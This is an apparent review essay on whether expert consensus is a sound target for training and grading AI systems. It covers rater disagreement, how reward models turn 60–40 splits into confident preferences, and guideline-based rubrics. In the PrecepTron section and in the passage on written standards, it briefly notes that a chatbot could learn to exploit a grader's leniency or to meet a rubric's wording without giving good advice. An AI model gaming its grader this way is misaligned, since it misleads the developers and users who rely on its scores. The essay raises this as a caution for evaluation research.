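Researchers designed the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method for judging medical procedures. A panel, typically of nine experts, reads a review of the evidence, and each member privately rates how appropriate a procedure is on a scale from 1 to 9. The members then meet, see how the group's ratings are spread, discuss the differences and rate again in private, without having to agree.

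The final label depends on both the median and the spread of the ratings. A median from 7 to 9 normally means "appropriate", but if at least three of the nine experts give a rating from 1 to 3 and at least three give one from 7 to 9, the label is "uncertain" whatever the median. For example, if six physicians give a chatbot's advice an 8 and three give it a 2, the median is 8 and a majority vote would approve the advice, but the label is "uncertain". That label is more useful to a developer than a forced verdict, as long as the training or testing procedure can use uncertain labels.

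### A blind check on human coders

Raters who discuss their standards in advance can still share a mistake. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Quality*, looked for such mistakes in the coding of 2,560 messages from a platform where schoolteachers use AI. Three human coders and five language models labelled the messages with 72 codes for topics such as grading or lesson planning. The human coders first held three rounds of calibration, in which they discussed difficult cases and wrote a common protocol.

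The coders agreed with one another more than with the models. When two people coded the same message, an average of 52% of the codes that either of them used were used by both. For a person and a model, the average was 30%, which makes the models worse by the usual standard.

An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then compared 855 pairs of code sets without knowing who or what had produced them. In the 515 comparisons between a person and a model where the researcher preferred one set, the person's set won 265 times (51.5%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%), a difference well within chance. Results varied widely between models, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 59% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37%.

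For some codes, the human coders agreed moderately well with each other, but the verifier preferred the models' choices. The verifier sided with the model 61% of the time when only the model had applied the code for skills in English language arts, and with the person 30% of the time when only the person had applied it. Liu and colleagues conclude that human consensus can reflect a shared bias towards applying codes too narrowly. The reverse was true of a code about adapting work to pupils at different levels, where the verifier sided with people 86% of the time and with models 27%.

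The evidence for a shared bias is indirect. Only about 285 messages had codes from all three people, and the verifier compared one person's codes with one model's. The study therefore did not directly test the choices the people agreed on. The verifier also chose between whole sets of codes, so the result for one code depended partly on the others in its set. Half of the codes had 18 or fewer contested comparisons.

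Liu and colleagues also used only one verifier, and they accept that another expert might have sided with the human coders. Their study therefore shows that agreement and one expert's preference can diverge, but not which is right. Several verifiers would give stronger evidence, although the researchers would then need a rule for settling disagreements among them.

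## Can the consensus of experts serve as a training target?

Expert consensus is a sound training target when experts apply the same standard and make their mistakes independently. If their standards differ, training on a single label per case teaches the model to give confident answers where the profession is divided. If the experts share a mistake, the model learns it too.

### What a reward model learns from a 60–40 split

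Most reward models rely on an equation that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The reward model gives answers A and B the scores r₁ and r₂, and the probability P that a rater prefers A depends only on the gap between the scores:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 0 means a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to reduce a quantity called the loss. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) defines the loss for each choice as −ln of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater preferred.

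Suppose 100 lawyers compare two drafts of a clause, and 60 prefer draft A. If the developer trains on all 100 choices, the average loss is

−0.6 ln P − 0.4 ln(1 − P)

The loss is lowest when P is 0.6, which requires a gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. With any larger gap, the 40 dissenting choices would raise the loss by more than the other 60 would lower it.

If the developer records only that A won, the loss is −ln P, which keeps falling as the score gap grows. It is 0.51 at a gap of 0.41, 0.13 at a gap of 2 and 0.007 at a gap of 5. In practice, the gap grows until training ends, the developer penalises extreme scores, or other examples push it down. The label is the same for a 60–40 split and a unanimous verdict, so it can't train the model to distinguish them.

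The developer can avoid this with only one lawyer per pair. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats one annotator's label as a random draw from the whole population's preferences. If a reward model is trained on thousands of similar pairs, each labelled by one lawyer, about 60% of the labels will favour the same kind of draft, and the gap will still settle near 0.41, whereas voting would make it larger.

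| Label for each pair | Share of labels that favour A | Gap that fits |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer's choice | 60% | 0.41 |
| Majority of 3 lawyers | 65% | 0.61 |
| Majority of 11 lawyers | 75% | 1.12 |
| Majority of the whole profession | 100% | no limit |

If a developer hires more lawyers to rate outputs but records only which output most of them preferred, the reward model becomes more confident even though lawyers are as divided as before.

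Even a score gap of 0.41 can largely eliminate the minority's preference from the finished chatbot. Training teaches the chatbot to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Suppose it was equally likely to write A or B before training. If the penalty has weight β, the odds of A after ideal training are e^(0.41/β) to 1. The chatbot then writes A 60% of the time if the weight is 1, and about 98% of the time if the weight is 0.1. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of majority views "preference collapse" in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*.

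### What each kind of label leaves out

A majority label doesn't show how many experts disagreed with it. An average of 3 could mean that everyone gave a 3 or that half the panel gave a 1 and the other half a 5. A vote share, such as "60% preferred A", shows the size of the minority but not who belongs to it.

Suppose ten clinicians compare two pairs of chatbot replies, and the more cautious reply gets six votes each time. The same six clinicians may have chosen it both times, or as few as two may have, but the vote shares are identical. Halpern and colleagues explain that infinitely many combinations of individual preferences can produce the same shares, so no amount of this data can reveal the true groups.

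A developer also can't tell from vote shares why people differ. If four of ten clinicians dissent, the label is 60–40 whether they misread the reply, pictured a frailer patient, or think a chatbot should always say that it is an AI. The developer should correct the misreading and add the missing detail about the patient, but would have to decide whether to require the disclosure.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that developers should publish each annotator's labels separately, along with information about the annotators. HelpSteer2, a public collection of rated answers, at first contained only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores. With such data, a researcher can see whether the same people dissent each time, but still has to ask them why.

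### Experiments with vote shares

Halpern and colleagues trained groups of reward models so that the fraction of models preferring an answer would match the fraction of annotators who did. They fitted the first model to the annotators' vote shares and each later one to the remaining error. For example, if annotators split 60–40 in favor of A, a group of five equally weighted models reproduces that split when three prefer A. A single model that prefers A predicts 100%, which gives a squared error of 0.4², or 0.16.

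The researchers tested groups of up to eight models on four datasets. Two to four models were enough to beat the lowest error that any single model could achieve, and the gains tapered off at around six. But this test counts only which answer each model ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry model that scores one answer 0.41 above another also predicts a 60–40 split, but the test would count that as a 100% preference for the higher-scored answer. The result therefore doesn't show that developers need several reward models to represent disagreement.

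The recorded vote shares were also rough, because each pair had an average of only 3.5 to 7.6 annotators in the three datasets with human annotators. If 60% of a profession prefers A, the members of a random panel of four will all choose A 13% of the time. Halpern and colleagues did not train chatbots on the results, so their study doesn't show whether users would get better answers.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) trains one reward model to predict both an answer's score and how widely opinions of it vary. The training data combine the share of annotators who preferred each answer with coarse labels for the quality of individual answers. The labels add information that vote shares lack, because a panel can split as evenly over two dangerous answers as over two excellent ones. In one version, however, the labels come from another reward model, so they reflect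 that model's standards.

Another approach is to predict each annotator's own labels. Teams in LeWiDi, a competition on learning from disagreement, tried this alongside methods that predict the overall distribution of labels. After the third competition, its organisers wrote in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) that researchers still need to work out how useful it is to model individuals or groups.

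Keeping contradictory choices in the training data without explaining them can harm a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes early experiments in which reward models trained on opposing preferences tended to learn irrelevant cues, such as text formatting. Stating the basis for each preference beforehand helped the developers avoid such conflicts. For a panel of clinicians, this would mean recording the reason for each vote, such as "prefers this reply because it contains a disclaimer."

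### What disagreement proves about error

If each case has one true yes-or-no answer, exactly one of two raters is wrong whenever they split. If they split on a share d of cases and are both wrong on a share b, their mean error rate is

d/2 + b

If every criterion has a true verdict, then whenever two physicians disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half their disagreement rate. Pairs of physicians in HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases, so on this assumption at least 11% of their marks are wrong. If both physicians are also wrong on another 5% of cases, the error rate is about 16%, but the disagreement rate is still 22.5%.

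In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) proposes that researchers who build an answer key from disagreeing experts should also report how accurate those experts could be, given how often they disagreed.

His data show how far the minimum can be from the actual error rate. He lists 25 comparisons of chatbot answers from MT-Bench, a test of model graders. For each one, the test's creators and GPT-4 chose the better answer or declared a tie. They differed on 11 comparisons. At least one of them must be wrong each time they differ, and both can be, since there are three possible verdicts, so their mean error rate is at least 22%. Judged against the votes of other human experts, the creators were wrong on 11 comparisons and GPT-4 on 13, a mean error rate of 48%. Both were wrong on 5 of the 14 comparisons where they agreed.

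The experts' votes are also a consensus, so the 48% may not be the true error rate either. Some questions also have no true answer, and Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that logic alone cannot show whether a correct answer key exists. If clinicians disagree about whether a chatbot must remind users that it is an AI, none of them is necessarily wrong, and the minimum doesn't apply.

### When consensus works

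The best argument for consensus is that independent errors tend to cancel out. Suppose raters mark good answers as good 80% of the time and bad answers as good 20% of the time. The gap between the two rates is 60 percentage points, instead of the 100 that perfect raters would produce, but good answers still score higher on average. A model that learns from many such marks can become more consistent than the raters.

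*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tested this idea with mathematics problems, whose answers a computer can check. The researchers reversed the same share of correct labels in two ways. Training still pushed every model in the right direction when they chose the labels independently, but the direction became steadily worse as they reversed more labels on the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones. On one small model, training no longer pushed in the right direction at all by the time 30% of the labels were wrong.

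No experts gave labels in that experiment, but expert panels can make both kinds of error. A physician who misreads a criterion makes an isolated mistake, but a panel that consistently overrates long, confident answers produces labels with a pattern that a model can learn, even when the experts agree closely.

The case for training on expert consensus is strongest for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a summary contains a particular fact. Developers can compare an expert panel's labels with a sample of known answers and look for patterns in the mistakes. A second panel with different training would provide another check, though both panels could still make the same error.

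### The case for preserving disagreement

Jafari and colleagues argue that developers should keep experts' disagreements in the training data. Discussion can reveal the right answer only if there is one, and they doubt that there always is in mental health. One of their psychiatrists told them, "There's no blood test for a good response." When clinicians have different outlooks, as their three did, making them agree would require some to give up a defensible view of care.

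Jafari and colleagues also describe averaging as a policy choice, because it affects who bears the risk. Strict disclaimers might keep some users from relying too heavily on a chatbot, but could drive away people who have no other support. Looser rules might keep those people talking but leave others confused about whether they are receiving treatment. Averaging the clinicians' grades settles this trade-off without anyone deciding how it should be settled. They add that patients, carers and community health workers may have different standards from psychiatrists, so even a complete record of psychiatrists' opinions would omit the views of some people with a stake in the answer.

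Jafari and colleagues suggest measuring agreement separately for each quality and averaging the grades only where agreement is adequate, rather than keeping every disagreement. Where agreement is too low, raters would state their clinical approach before they begin, so that the developer can see which approach produced which grades. For a tool with a single purpose, such as a crisis line, the developer could give more weight to clinicians whose approach suits it. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting doesn't work for a general chatbot, because it may be unclear whether a user is curious about coping strategies or in immediate danger.

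One objection is that a chatbot still has to give each user a reply. A record of the disagreement shows the developer the options, but someone has to choose among them or write a rule for choosing. Another objection is that some disagreements aren't worth preserving. The psychiatrists' rubric combined disclaimers and referrals in one scale, so a model trained to reproduce their grades would learn the effects of that flaw along with their values.

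Jafari and colleagues also propose using high disagreement as a signal for more cautious behaviour or human review. This is easier to defend, because caution makes sense whether experts differ over values, missing information or a fact that some of them overlooked. But developers can only see disagreement on replies that experts have already rated, so a deployed chatbot would have to predict whether they would split on a new one. In HealthBench, predictions of disagreement from the text were barely better than guessing. Broad categories, such as messages about suicide, would be easier to recognise, but using them would send many uncontroversial replies for review.

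### Practice guidelines as the target

Medicine traditionally ranks expert opinion as weak evidence. *Med-R²* (2025), a paper on AI systems that search the medical literature, ranks systematic reviews highest, followed by randomised trials and cohort studies, and places expert opinion last because it is prone to bias.

Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* that HealthBench's reliance on physicians' opinions risks turning regional biases and personal quirks into a standard for everyone. They are particularly concerned about poorer countries, because HealthBench gives little coverage to neglected tropical diseases and its criteria may not match local guidelines.

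One proposal is to base rewards on clinical practice guidelines, which are published recommendations for treating particular conditions. Each criterion would refer to a specific version of a guideline and would count for more if its evidence were rated more certain under GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence. Override rules would cover situations that the guideline doesn't fit, and data on patient outcomes would be used to adjust the rewards.

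Some medical benchmarks tie their scoring criteria to written sources. *GAPS* (2025) generates its rubrics automatically from guidelines, and criticises HealthBench for letting people write and weight criteria without explaining why one matters more than another. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* draws on about 40,000 documents and links each medical claim in its criteria to the passage that supports it, along with details such as the patients it covers and the threshold for treatment. If a guideline changes, the developer can find every criterion that depends on it. A physician who disagrees with a score can read the supporting passage, whereas a consensus label gives no reason.

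But experts write guidelines too. *Association between quality of clinical practice guidelines and citations* (2013) notes that several studies found that guidelines vary greatly in scope, rigour and overall quality. The evidence-traceable benchmark also accepts professional consensus statements and textbooks, and ranks its sources in tiers that nobody has validated as a grading system. A guideline can still be better than a panel's first impressions, because its writers have usually reviewed the research and published their reasoning, though how much better depends on the guideline.

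Expert opinion ranks as the lowest form of evidence on whether treatments work, but that ranking is easy to misapply to the grading of AI replies. A physician who marks whether a reply tells the user to call an ambulance is judging what the reply says, which a clinical trial cannot determine. Linking HealthBench's criteria to guidelines would make the criteria easier to justify, but physicians might still disagree about whether an answer meets them.

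Guidelines also leave many of a chatbot's decisions open. Jafari and colleagues point out that mental health guidelines are written for clinicians who care for a patient over time, and can't be directly used to judge a single reply. A guideline may recommend which drug to try first for depression, but not how to answer someone who is frightened and has not mentioned any symptoms.

### Fitting a grader to one panel

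A developer who wants to train on a particular panel's judgments may not need many of them. Buckley and colleagues trained their grading model, PrecepTron, on physicians' scores for 2 to 46 cases per task. They started with Qwen3-32B, an openly available model, and used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original model unchanged. They trained a separate set of these weights for each rubric.

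Each case can have many responses, so the training data was larger than the number of cases suggests. The two cases for the 19-point diagnostic rubric came with 93 scored responses. Where physicians had settled on one score, PrecepTron learned that score. Where several physicians had scored a response without settling their differences, the researchers picked one of the scores at random. They also repeated examples of the rarer scores so that the model wouldn't learn to give only the most common one. Without this repetition, weighted kappa on the consultation notes fell from 0.72 to 0.51, although percent agreement hardly changed.

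Training raised the model's agreement with physicians on all five tasks, by 4 to 15 percentage points. On the *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, agreement rose from 82% to 92%, matching the physicians' agreement with one another. On the 19-point rubric, it rose from 46% to 61%, below the physicians' 67%. That was about twice the agreement of GPT-5 (30%) and Claude Opus 4.6 (28%), but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 68% without this training. Putting a few scored examples in the prompt instead was unreliable, and on the consultation notes it lowered the original model's agreement from 76% to 67%.

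The gains were uneven, and on the emergency cases weighted kappa fell from 0.68 to 0.60 even though percent agreement rose. Still, when Buckley and colleagues used PrecepTron to rescore the responses from five earlier studies, excluding the cases it had trained on, it reproduced the studies' main findings.

This is good evidence that a model can learn a panel's standards, including those that the written rubric doesn't mention, but it is no evidence that those standards are right. Buckley and colleagues say that PrecepTron inherits each panel's preferences and biases. In one example, it gave full marks to a borderline list of diagnoses, which they think may reflect the leniency of the physicians who trained it. If a developer used PrecepTron's scores as a reward, the trained chatbot could learn to exploit that leniency.

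Buckley and colleagues propose replacing one panel's preferences with another's. Specialists could score a small set of responses that generalists had already scored, or local physicians could do the same to adapt a national benchmark. A grader trained on the new scores would then rescore all the models. If the ranking stayed the same, the original result wouldn't depend on that choice of panel. If it changed, the developer would have to decide which panel's standards the chatbot should follow. Both panels should score the same cases, because a grader trained on only two cases may otherwise pick up differences between the cases rather than between the physicians.

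### Nine experts who were hard to imitate

Individual experts' standards can be much harder to learn. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tried to make a language model score business proposals the way particular experts had. An AI system wrote the proposals from patents, and nine experts, three from language-technology research and six from the IT industry, scored them on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness.

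The researchers trained and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, on each expert's scores separately. They counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the expert's score exactly.

| Method | Average accuracy across experts | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions only | 16% | 2% and 34% |
| Instructions with a few of the expert's scores | 27% | 11% and 44% |
| Fine-tuning on the expert's scores | 33% | 22% and 46% |
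| Model editing with the expert's background | 29% | 20% and 39% |

Model editing changes selected weights directly, here using a few of the expert's scores. The researchers also asked the experts to explain how they judged each quality, and added the explanations to the editing. Accuracy fell for seven experts (from 32% to 18% for one of them), stayed the same for one and rose for one. Adding the experts' reasoning about particular proposals also lowered accuracy for seven of the nine.

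Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skills they can't fully put into words. That may be true, but the experts wrote their explanations after they had finished scoring, so they may have described standards they hadn't used. The small model may also have been poor at applying written criteria. A fairer test would collect the criteria before scoring and give them to a stronger model or another expert.

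Some of the results suggest a problem with the model's scores rather than with hidden expertise. Averaged across experts and numbers of edits, accuracy was 36% for technical validity but only 4% for innovativeness. On a scale with ten or fewer grades, random guessing would be right at least 10% of the time. The model's scores for innovativeness were probably consistently too high or too low, which a simple adjustment might correct. Lin and colleagues say the differences arise because some qualities are easier to judge from the proposal's text. But they include market size among the easier qualities, although they said earlier that judging it often requires outside knowledge.

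Lin and colleagues also asked experts to score some proposals again after about three months. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one. Given that inconsistency, the fine-tuned models' average accuracy of 33% is less of a failure than it appears. The experts were still far more consistent than the edited models, because none of their scores moved by more than one point, while 42% of the edited models' predictions were off by at least two. Lin and colleagues don't report how many scores the retest covered, but it may have been as few as eight, since all three percentages are multiples of one eighth.

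The contrast with PrecepTron is partly due to how the studies measured accuracy. Buckley and colleagues accepted a margin of one point or 10% of the scale, and with a one-point margin the edited business models would have been right 58% of the time instead of 28%. Physicians also had rubrics that specified much of what earned a point, while a business expert had to decide what made an idea innovative. The business study therefore gives some support to the view that experts have different standards that are hard to learn, at least for open-ended judgments. But it can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the experts, because its accuracy figures compare each expert with a model and don't measure how often the experts agreed with one another.

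### Five possible targets

"Expert judgment" can refer to at least five different targets, and evidence that supports one may not support another.

| Target | What the model learns to match | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Typical expert | the verdict most members of the profession would give | Separate panels reach the same verdicts, which also match known answers |
| Best expert | the verdict of a selected specialist | The specialist is more accurate than the majority on new cases |
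| Panel after discussion | the verdict after experts exchange reasons | Discussion corrects more mistakes than it introduces |
| Written standard | what a guideline, statute or style guide requires | Following the standard works better than experts' departures from it |
| Measured outcomes | what happens after people use the answer | A trial shows that the trained model leads to better results |

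Suppose a man who has had back pain for a week, with no warning signs, asks a chatbot whether he needs a scan. Most physicians on a panel might say yes because a scan would reassure him, while a spine specialist might say no. The panel might change its verdict after one member explains that early scans often lead to unnecessary treatment. Guidelines commonly advise against routine scans here, and a trial could test whether patients who follow that advice recover as well. A developer who asks for "the expert answer" could get either verdict, depending on how the answer is obtained.

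The typical expert is a reasonable training target when the chatbot should behave as most of the profession would, but a poor one when common practice is out of date. The best expert might avoid that problem but is hard to identify. If ten equally good physicians, each right 85% of the time, took a test of 50 cases, luck alone would raise the top score to about 92%. The developer would need to retest the top scorer on new cases before giving that person's verdicts more weight.

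Panel discussion is worthwhile if it brings out facts that some members missed. Members' private ratings can show whether it does, just as they can reveal deference. When members disagree about values, more discussion may bring them to agree, but there is no known answer against which to check whether their ratings have improved.

Written standards suit professions that already have them. A project's style guide can settle whether a programmer should add a comment, even if reviewers' tastes differ, and a court's ruling can settle which reading of a statute a legal answer should follow. But the medical experiments with rubrics showed that a model can learn to satisfy the wording of a standard without giving good advice. The developer therefore also needs to test the model with criteria or experts that weren't used in its training.

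Measured outcomes are the most direct evidence when the aim is to help people. Programming already uses them to some extent, since tests show whether code works. In medicine, outcomes are slow and expensive to measure. If a chatbot's advice led to serious harm for 1 user in 1,000, a trial would need about 47,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model had halved the rate. Some harms also take years to appear. A psychiatrist interviewed by Jafari and colleagues gave the example of a reply that reassures someone today but delays treatment for years.

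Using outcomes still requires judgment, because someone has to choose which ones to measure. A psychiatrist who puts safety first might count injuries and emergency admissions, while one who cares most about engagement might count how many users go on to seek help. If one chatbot did better on the first measure in a trial and another did better on the second, the two psychiatrists could agree on the results and still prefer different chatbots.
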